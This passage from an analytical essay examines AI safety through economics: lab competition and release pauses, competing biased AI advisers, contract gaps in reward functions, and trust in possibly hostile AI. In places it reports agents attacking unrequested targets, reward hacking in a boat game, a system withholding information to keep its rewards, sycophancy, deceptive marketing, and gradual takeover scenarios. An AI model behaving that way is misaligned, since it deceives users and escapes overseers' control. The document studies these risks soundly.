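The delay also looks smaller given how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, which it didn't, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the previous year's pace.

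Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. The wait is short, but unlike a delayed release, it limits the company's use of AI to speed up its own research.

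The three-lab model discussed earlier predicts that rivals will slow down a little when one lab does. It is too soon to tell whether they will. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but it did so before Anthropic announced the delay.

### Giving way to competition

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that, hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use. Like Miller's investor who declines to fund the mine, Anthropic lost business by refusing, and OpenAI took it.

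Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The race models would predict this as competition becomes closer.

Some companies' safety rules allow for competition from the start. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to that posed by existing models and other technologies. If existing models give an attacker a 5% chance of success and a new one raises that to 6%, the developer counts only the extra percentage point. Ten successive releases, each adding one point, could all pass this test and together raise the chance to 15%.

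*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the financial pressure on AI developers. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which they could justify only with steadily better models, and their customers could switch to cheaper open-weight models. Most of the $7 trillion is still to come, and investors will provide it only if they expect a return, so even a company that rationally ignores what it has already spent faces this pressure.

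Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models. Others thought companies could scale AI safely, or pointed out that companies selling unsafe products might face civil or criminal liability.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources were anonymous, and Mills does not estimate how many employees agree with them.

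OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some people at the companies want to reserve the strongest models for internal use, but no outside customers could then complain about those models' mistakes or take their business elsewhere. The developer would lose sales but could still use the models to speed up its research.

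### What outsiders can measure

Bengio and colleagues give reasons why a market may supply too little safety. Companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace. Much of the harm falls on third parties. Competition forces companies to choose between speed and safety, and governments face a similar choice when they treat AI as a source of national advantage.

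Lawsuits may not correct this. Responsibility for an accident can be split between the developer, the company that built the application and the user, and a victim may be unable to show which design choice caused it. Bengio and colleagues also describe safety measures that several developers adopted voluntarily, so companies don't always follow the worst incentives. But there is limited evidence that these measures work over the long term, and one study found that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

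The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices. In the July edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The three highest grades went to companies leading the race. That fits the result of Armstrong and colleagues that strong teams have room to be careful while weak ones cut corners. But rich companies can also hire more safety staff, and they face more scrutiny. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

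The index combines technical risk assessment with governance and transparency. It doesn't certify that any particular model is safe, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes. The Future of Life Institute (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead partly to relatively strong transparency. A careful company that published little could therefore score below a less careful one that published a lot.

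A narrower rating by Guidelight AI Standards reversed the order. It graded five developers on their published plans for containing an AI system that escapes their control. According to the design company ZURB, OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described its steps, while Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. ZURB's account mentions that plans may be vague because a company that breaks a specific promise can face a claim of deceptive marketing. A law meant to keep companies honest may therefore discourage precise promises.

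Figures on safety spending would be a better test, but they are scarce. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, without giving a number. For lack of data, the three-lab model assumes that labs devote 5% of their compute to safety. Evidence about staff is also scarce. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February, but that doesn't show how many people work on safety in the rest of the company.

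Companies also choose which of their decisions to make public. They have good reason to announce a costly delay and little reason to announce a test they skipped. The estimates of what restraint cost Anthropic come mainly from its chief executive. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay was for safety or had an ordinary technical cause.

Even full disclosure wouldn't show how much competition matters, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would behave if OpenAI didn't exist. The closest substitute is to compare a company's behaviour before and after its rivals catch up. The pause commitments weakened as competition grew, but over the same period the models became more capable and companies learned more about the risks. Any of these changes might have led a company to weaken its commitments.

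### Why a developer would ask to be slowed down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the whole industry to slow down. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and because, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

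His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company owns xAI, responded favourably.

When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, critics had already accused Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing and of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes a fortnight in which both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public.

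Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all the cynical explanations are false. Many experts with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Some employees have also given up a lot of money to raise the alarm. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

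Alexander also points out that Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei was already worried about an arms race and hoped that AI organisations would cooperate. Alexander adds that these supposed plots would be very poor business strategy.

This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that executives and senior researchers sound more sensible in the press and express more fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That is also hard to reconcile with marketing, because people using fear as advertising would presumably express more of it in public than in private.

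The best cynical case is that people who sincerely fear AI can still favour remedies that suit their own company, perhaps without noticing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every company slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His beliefs in 2013 can't settle whether the policy he proposed in 2026 was also convenient for Anthropic.

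Relief from competition explains this part of the proposal well. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rules binding everyone can benefit every company in a race, so a developer could want them for both safety and profit. An insider quoted by Fortune (2026) said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which a common rule would reduce. But this motive alone would give Anthropic no reason to delay its own training before anyone else agreed to do the same.

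*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a commercial reason for a company to act alone. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Amodei writes that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for talented staff can reward safety even when customers don't notice it. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best when the careful company is in the lead. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so the strategy may increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

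Whether it is reasonable to suspect Anthropic of wanting to keep rivals out depends on the details of the rules. An audit that costs 10 hardly matters to a company with revenue of 10,000, but it could ruin one with revenue of 20. Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter rules on small companies that are not near the frontier, according to an analysis in Lawfare. That would protect most start-ups, though not one that was about to catch up with Anthropic. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, whereas a company seeking protection from rivals would probably prefer a single national rule that overrode stricter state laws.

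Sincere fear and a wish for relief from competition fit this record better than marketing does. Even if Amodei is entirely sincere, Karpf's question about who should set the pace remains, because Anthropic would gain or lose depending on where the limits were set. Outside evaluators are supposed to help, but they have a conflict of interest too. Mills reports distrust of some independent safety groups because of their close ties to the industry and a shared pool of investors and funders.

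## Competition among imperfectly aligned AI systems

The company behind an AI system may want its users to buy a product or vote a certain way. A second opinion from a rival company's system might help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user with several misaligned AI systems can do as well as one with a single perfectly aligned system, if the companies' biases cancel out and some other assumptions hold.

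### Two biased advisers

Suppose a homeowner's boiler has broken down. There is a 60% chance that it is worn out and a 40% chance that it is worth repairing. The right choice between replacing and repairing it is worth 6 to her, and the wrong one is worth 2. She can't tell which is right, but two AI systems can. One belongs to a company that sells boilers and the other to a company that repairs them. Each company cares about her payoff as much as she does, but also gets an extra 6 if her choice brings it business. The average payoffs are:

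| What the homeowner does | Homeowner | Boiler seller | Repair company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the right choice | 6 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Always replaces | 4.4 | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| Always repairs | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.6 |

Without advice, she replaces the boiler and gets 4.4. If the seller has the only AI system, it gives her no information and she still gets 4.4. If the repair company has the only one, its best plan is to recommend a repair for every repairable boiler and for two-thirds of the worn-out ones. A recommendation to repair is then right exactly half the time, which is just enough for her to follow it, and she gets 4.4 again.

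Two systems together can do better. Whatever she does, the companies' payoffs add up to twice hers plus 6. If she gets less than 6, their total is below 18, so at least one company gets less than it would if she knew the truth. That company can gain by offering honest advice, because she would then use its system. So only an outcome in which she gets the full 6 can last.

### The convex hull condition

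The example works because the companies' biases cancel. Averaging their goals adds 3 to both choices, which leaves the homeowner's ranking unchanged. The convex hull of a set of utility functions is the collection of all their weighted averages, and Collina and colleagues require the user's utility function to lie close to it. If *u* is her utility and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are those of the *k* companies, or providers, there must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ and a constant *c* such that

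|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The number ε is the largest error that remains. In the boiler example, both weights are one half, *c* is −3 and ε is zero. Nobody has to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

The paper's main example is a doctor who consults AI systems from rival drug companies. Each company prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs. Suppose three companies sell one drug each, and each gets a bonus of 3 when the doctor prescribes its drug. Averaging the companies' goals adds 1 to the value of every drug, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would. But this works only if every treatment has a sponsor. If the best treatment is sometimes exercise,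 which none of the companies sells, the average undervalues it by 1 compared with the drugs, and the smallest possible ε is 0.5.

The condition could also hold if every developer tried to match the user's goals and missed at random, because independent errors tend to cancel. According to the paper, with ten actions, ten states and utilities between 0 and 1, 415 systems would be enough to make it at least 95% likely that ε is no more than 0.1. Fewer might be enough, but only a handful of companies compete at the frontier.

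### What the user is guaranteed

The game has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a rule for how its system responds in any conversation, as a company does when it releases a model with fixed weights.
2. The user learns these rules, for example by trying the systems, and decides how to question them.
3. The systems receive information that she lacks, and she talks to them.
4. She acts, and everyone's payoff depends on her action and the state of the world.

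Providers gain only from what the user does after consulting them, not from the consultation itself. The theorems compare her payoff in every equilibrium of the game with the payoff she would get from a single perfectly aligned system.

The most general theorem applies when the user evaluates the systems and then uses only the best one, as an employer might before signing a contract. If the convex hull condition holds, she gets at least the perfectly aligned payoff minus 2ε. The proof adds weights to the boiler argument. If she got less, some provider would gain by switching to the rule a perfectly aligned system would use. The doctor whose best option is sometimes exercise would lose at most 1 on average. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) found a similar benefit for a user who picks one adviser, but it assumed that the advisers are slightly unsure of each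 other's preferences, which Collina and colleagues don't need to assume.

The same bound holds if the user consults every system before each decision, provided we also assume that her behaviour does not depend on which provider switches to the ideal rule. This assumption is true whenever a perfectly aligned system could teach her the best action, since she would take that action whoever recommended it.

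Another theorem allows for a less rational user, who reports her estimates honestly and picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best. It assumes that her information and the systems' information overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. Her payoff then falls short of the full-information payoff by 2ε plus some losses that shrink as conversations get longer. But with ten actions, it takes about 10²³ rounds of conversation to guarantee that these extra losses are below half of the utility scale. Real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

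The providers also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so their biases cancel. Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer presents every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. After hearing both, the judge gets 5/3 on average, instead of the 2 from always being correct. Convicting everyone without listening would also give 5/3.

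A single imperfectly aligned AI adviser can still be of some use. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a user who answers a list of yes-or-no questions with help from an AI system whose goal is to get her to say yes as often as possible. She gets at most 50% more answers right than she would without help. She gains nothing if the questions are unrelated, but in one example with six related questions she gets 26% more right.

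### Evidence for the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AI systems' judgements can match a person's better than any single system's can. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios using a prompt that stood in for the user. It then scored them using 100 reworded versions of that prompt, which stood in for imperfect attempts to copy the user's values. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. In a similar experiment on film ratings, with real viewers' average scores as the target, the reduction was about 71%. An unweighted average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version.

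In a comparison of nine language models with people's answers to US opinion surveys, weighted combinations of the models consistently matched individual respondents better than the best single model did.

This supports the theorems only loosely, because they bound the largest error, while the experiments measured the average error. The experiments also used a hundred prompts for the same model rather than providers with rival commercial interests. In a separate test, the researchers computed equilibria for small simulated markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and in most cases adding a second provider improved the user's outcome significantly.

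### Users who want different things

The theorems treat all users as one person with one set of goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) allows users to differ. If providers can tailor their systems to each user, a similar guarantee holds for everyone, under a version of the convex hull condition that applies to each user separately. However, the benchmark is weaker. It is a perfectly aligned system that has only the information the relevant providers have in common, so a provider might still hide something that only it knows.

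The guarantee can fail completely if each provider has to offer everyone the same system, as with an open-weight model. Suppose one provider wants Ann to be well informed but cares more about keeping Ben ignorant, and another wants Ben to be well informed but cares more about keeping Ann ignorant. With personalised systems, the first informs Ann and the second informs Ben. But a public system that informs one of them informs both, so neither provider reveals anything.

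### When competition doesn't help

Competition can't remove a bias that all the providers share. Suppose the second company in the example installed new boilers instead of repairing old ones, so that each replacement brought both companies business and the extra 6. Both would be content to say nothing, and the homeowner could be back at 4.4. Flattery may be one such bias. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When an online community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time on average.

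AI systems also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging three such forecasts reduces the error variance by only 15%, whereas averaging three independent forecasts would reduce it by 67%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models, so improving the models may not make their mistakes less similar.

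Besides making similar factual errors, AI models may be converging on similar goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' measured preferences become more alike as the models get larger, and suggests overlapping training data as the cause. This is harmful only if they converge on something the user doesn't want. The measured preferences may also be less stable than they look, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context.

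Collusion is a separate danger, because an equilibrium only rules out gains by one provider acting alone. In the boiler example, the seller gains 0.8 if the homeowner stays ignorant and the repair company loses 4, so the seller gains too little to pay the repair company to keep quiet. But if a sale is worth an extra 30 to the seller instead of 6, the convex hull condition still holds, with a weight of 1/6 on the seller and 5/6 on the repair company, because the average then adds 5 to both choices. The seller now gains 10.4 from her ignorance, which is more than enough to pay the repair company to keep quiet.

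Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that competition between advisers can increase or reduce the information they reveal, depending on what each can communicate. In a laboratory experiment reported in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), two competing advisers together revealed more than a single adviser did.

The theorems also assume that users can tell which system serves them best. If users instead choose the system they enjoy most, providers will compete to make their systems enjoyable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers. The version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for one told to agree with the user. In studies with 398 people, users rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than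 the others, though it made no detectable difference to the quality of the emails they wrote with its help.

Competition for an audience may make AI less honest. In simulations reported in *Moloch's Bargain*, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

Finally, the guarantee protects only the user. Cheng and colleagues asked people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who talked to a flattering system felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to a more critical one. Part of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, who had no say in the choice of system. Competition can deliver direct alignment without social alignment. A shared bias can even be useful here. If every provider is equally unwilling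 to help with fraud, no weighted average of their goals matches the fraudster's.

Prices can also restrain misaligned AI through wages, but harm to outsiders weakens this effect too. In Pinter's model, when AI agents divert capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, demand for human workers falls and wages drop. Lower wages make useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents partly value profit, they divert less capacity. But the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy lowers the expected profit from useful work without lowering the reward for the unauthorised task, so the agents divert more.

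### Better advice and riskier races

In several of the race models, extra competitors make a catastrophe more likely. In the market for advice, an extra provider can't weaken the guarantee, because the convex hull condition allows it a weight of zero. These results are compatible because they concern different decisions. In race models, developers decide how much effort to put into safety before they release a system. Collina and colleagues assume that the systems already exist, that providers can make them honest without spending time or money, and that they affect the world only through what the user decides to do.

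The proof also assumes that providers who want to offer honest advice know how to build a system that gives it. Competition for users gives them a reason to build one, but a race may leave them too little time to learn how. And if a system could act on its own and cause a disaster, good advice from rival systems might not protect anyone.

A merger between two AI companies could make development safer by ending a race between them, but it could also make their AI systems less reliable as advisers by removing the competition that pushed the companies to provide honest advice. One possible compromise is to have a few careful developers and many competing deployers. But deployers that build on the same model may inherit its biases, which competition between them wouldn't remove.

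## The AI system as an agent whose goals are unknown

Competition among providers can make AI advice honest only if each provider can build the system it intends. Developers often can't, because training may give a system goals that nobody chose or even knows about. The system is then an agent with its own goals. Economists have spent decades studying how to delegate work to people whose goals or actions are hidden, and some now apply the same methods to AI.

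### Why a reward function has gaps

A contract sets what a worker will get for what she does. A reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, does a similar job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that both have gaps for much the same reasons. Nobody can write an ideal contract, which would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that wipes out the crop. Such gaps remain because people can't think of everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't enforce a term that depends on something they can't verify.

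OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system found that it could score well by circling around targets without finishing the race. A more careful designer might have avoided that mistake, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that gaps between a system's rewards and what its designer wants are in general "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Some gaps are deliberate. Two companies may leave a contract term open because they expect to know more later, and a developer may release a system and plan to improve its rewards, risking damage in the meantime. A very capable system might also anticipate the change and withhold information to keep its original rewards.

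Contracts between people work despite their gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and after its training someone puts a vase of water in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function doesn't cover vases. A human mover who is also paid only per box walks around it, because she knows that her contract has implied terms as well as written ones. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty.

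Courts and customs supply these implied terms, and both sides know this before they sign, so the customer needn't worry much about forgetting to mention vases. The mover is protected too, since no court would expect her to finish the job if the customer locked her out.

The robot has no reputation to lose and no money to pay damages, and it doesn't feel guilt. It also lacks the mover's ability to predict what other people would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think fines and exclusion would be hard to apply to machines, but that guilt has a natural counterpart, because a developer could train a system to predict whether a community would judge an action wrongful and to count the action as a loss if so.

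They advise against programming in a fixed list of values, because the right answer depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the mover should probably let the vase break. If the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods, perhaps she shouldn't. Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from text, so a current system could probably predict how the customer would react. To match the mover, it must also give that prediction enough weight to change what it does.

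Economists also deal with gaps in contracts by selling the business to the agent. An owner keeps the profits, so she has a reason to deal sensibly with situations that no contract covers. Yoo and Giannetti's contract, in which the developer keeps the full value of the result, works the same way. For an AI system, the equivalent would be to give it the true human utility function, which amounts to solving the whole alignment problem.

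As a smaller step, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system that tags photographs could also be rewarded for the social network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. Google's software once labelled Black people as gorillas, and these wider rewards would have heavily penalized that error. But they would bring the system closer to the company's interests, which is direct alignment, so they would still not account for harm that didn't affect the company's revenue or reputation.

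### Rewarding only what is easy to measure

Leaving something out of a contract does more harm when the contract rewards something else. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their standard example is teaching, where pupils' test scores are easy to measure but their creativity is not.

Suppose the teacher is willing to work 8 hours a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. Spending *h* hours on a task is worth √*h* to the pupils, so each task has diminishing returns. The school asks for 4 hours of test preparation and 4 of creative work, which are worth √4 + √4 = 4. It then offers a bonus for test scores. The teacher now works 9 hours, all on test preparation, and the pupils get √9 = 3, a quarter less than before, even though the school is paying for an extra hour.

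The model explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has a good measure of output and its workers respond strongly to bonuses. The same problem arises with a self-driving car. A developer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for helping traffic flow by accommodating other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that the developer may have to weaken the reward for speed, or the car will fail to accommodate other drivers.

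Weakening a reward probably works better for some AI systems than for others. A teacher still teaches without a bonus because she is willing to do some work for its own sake. A system that learns only from rewards has no such willingness, so weakening a reward may just make it worse at the task. A language model is somewhere in between because it picks up many habits from human text before reward training begins.

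### Whether agency theory predicts a catastrophe

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people might lose control of AI without any sudden takeover. AI systems would become very good at pursuing what is easy to measure, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, while people got less of what they really want. Some systems would also seek influence, and might eventually seize control. Robin Hanson, who had argued for years against Yudkowsky's fear of a sudden leap in AI, replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this story doesn't fit what economists know about agents.

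His argument depends on agency rents, which are what an agent earns beyond the cost of its work because the principal can't see everything. Suppose hard work costs an employee 4, and her boss catches half of all slacking but can do nothing worse than refuse to pay. At a wage of *w*, she gets *w* − 4 from working hard and an average of *w*/2 from slacking. She works hard only if the wage is at least 8, so her rent is 4. If the boss caught a quarter of the slacking, the wage would have to be 16 and the rent would be 12.

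Hanson finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work. An agent that becomes twice as productive might then take twice the rent, and the principal would still gain. As Hanson reads Christiano's story, the losses would have to grow so fast that people ended up worse off than if they had never used AI. Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support that. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which he takes to mean infinitely smart ones, yet they typically produce only modest rents. He suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers would do better with more capable ones.

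Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, answered with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England was twelve when Richard III, his protector, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Business agents rarely seize power from their employers because courts and police would punish them, so Hanson's argument assumes that institutions could also restrain powerful AI systems. But the examples can't show that capable advisers are especially dangerous to weak rulers. As a commenter pointed out, that would require comparing how often advisers depose child rulers with how often they depose adult ones.

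The fullest response is Carlier and Davidson's (2020) literature review, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They asked Christiano whether his story requires enormous agency rents, and he said that ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich and influential. People might be better off in absolute terms and still have a smaller share of influence over the future, and they could lose much more if a conflict followed. An agency model measures how much the agent can extract while doing its job. It doesn't count harm the agent later does with its earnings, such as buying a gun with saved wages and shooting the principal.

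Carlier and Davidson also consider the older scenario, associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a system pursues a simple goal in a way its designers never imagined. In an example they cite from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone asks a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it develops a fast-acting catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out this kind of accident.

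An economist could drop that assumption, but Daniel Garrett, one of the economists they consulted, explained that the result would be too obvious to interest anyone. A principal who rewards an outcome without knowing that a deadly method can produce it may end up paying for that method.

The review found a similar gap for intelligence. After a long search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson's observation that economists haven't found smarter agents to be more troublesome is weak evidence, because they have hardly studied the question. Small changes to an agency model's assumptions can also change its conclusions a lot.

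In a comment on Carlier and Davidson's review, Hanson objected that they had overstated his position. He had claimed only that people who think AI is radically different should have to argue for that view. He added that anyone can complain that a theory makes unproven assumptions, and that real agents surprise their principals all the time. If such surprises explained many real failures, he said, economists would have a good reason to model them. Carlier and Davidson conceded that the accident scenario requires people to overlook far more than they usually do, and that this counts somewhat against it, but they thought a sudden and massive gap in intelligence could cause people to overlook that much.

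Hanson seems right that agency theory gives no general reason to expect ruin, and Carlier and Davidson are right that it gives little reassurance either. Hanson's list of what makes agents troublesome may be more useful than the argument about intelligence. It includes hiding their actions, being hard to replace and being able to coordinate easily. Thousands of copies of one AI model might coordinate very easily, but a customer can switch to a rival model more easily than an employer can replace an experienced worker.

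### Limiting what a possibly hostile AI can affect

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a narrower problem that can be solved with a model. Someone wants advice from an AI that is either aligned, with exactly her goals, or misaligned, with exactly the opposite goals. She can't tell which, so she has to decide how much influence to give the advice.

Their example is a hospital that chooses which patients get a risky treatment, such as an operation for an irregular heartbeat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. From past data, the hospital knows how many patients need the treatment but not which ones.

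The hospital picks an extra attribute, such as patients' diets or the timing of their irregular heartbeats. It knows how many patients have the attribute but not whether they are more likely to need treatment. The AI knows this and reports the likelihood of need among patients with the attribute and among those without it. The hospital then treats every group with a reported likelihood of at least one half. An aligned AI tells the truth. A misaligned AI can lie about who needs the treatment, but its figures must add up to the total in the hospital's data, or the hospital would notice.

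Suppose 40 of 100 patients need the treatment, and the hospital chooses an attribute that 40 patients have. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who need it, and an aligned AI reports this. The hospital treats them and gains 40. In the worst case, they are again exactly the patients who need it, but a misaligned AI reports that none of them do and that two-thirds of the other 60 do, which still gives the correct total of 40. The hospital treats the 60 patients who don't need it and loses 60.

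A rarer attribute is safer. If only 19 patients have it, the AI can claim at most that 40 of the other 81 need treatment. That is just under half, so the hospital will never treat them, and a misaligned AI can do harm only among the 19. The hospital's main options are:

| Policy | Patients with the attribute | Payoff if the AI is aligned | Payoff if it is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 |
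| Hedge | 19 | 19 | −19 |
| Trust | 40 | 40 | −60 |

If the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is misaligned, trust is worth 20 on average and hedging is worth 11.4. At 40%, trust is worth nothing and hedging is worth 3.8. The hospital should trust the AI when the chance is below about a third, hedge between a third and a half, and ignore the AI above a half. (These averages treat the two extreme cases as the only possibilities.)

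Hedging is unnecessary when fewer than a third of patients need treatment. If 30 of 100 patients need it and 30 have the attribute, the AI can claim a likelihood of at most 30/70, or 43%, for the other 70, which is too low to get the hospital to treat them. Each extra patient with the attribute therefore adds 1 to the best case and subtracts 1 from the worst, so the hospital should trust the AI fully if it is more likely to be aligned than misaligned. A hospital that refused to risk mistreating more than 10 patients could choose an attribute that at most 10 patients have. A similar result holds when more than two-thirds need treatment.

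Hospitals already sort patients into subgroups, for example by age. Fudenberg and Liang show that as a hospital grows more suspicious that the AI is misaligned, it should withdraw its trust one subgroup at a time, ending with those where the share of patients who need the treatment is closest to 50%. If the shares in two subgroups are 65% and 52%, the paper's formulas imply that the hospital should start hedging in the first when the chance of misalignment reaches 12.5%, and in the second only at about 48%. Hedging in the second gives up more of the AI's potential benefit because it leaves the AI able to influence just 4% of the patients. Once the chance of misalignment passes 50%, the hospital should stop relying on the AI for any patient.

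So far, the hospital has not known how informative an attribute could be. In the main result, which holds when at most a third of patients need treatment, the hospital can choose attributes with known limits on how informative they are. It should pick out a rare group whose members might all need the treatment and leave everyone else in a single pool where some people still need it. The attribute can then prove that a patient needs treatment, but never that a patient doesn't. This protects the hospital from the worst lies, because some members of any group it treats will benefit.

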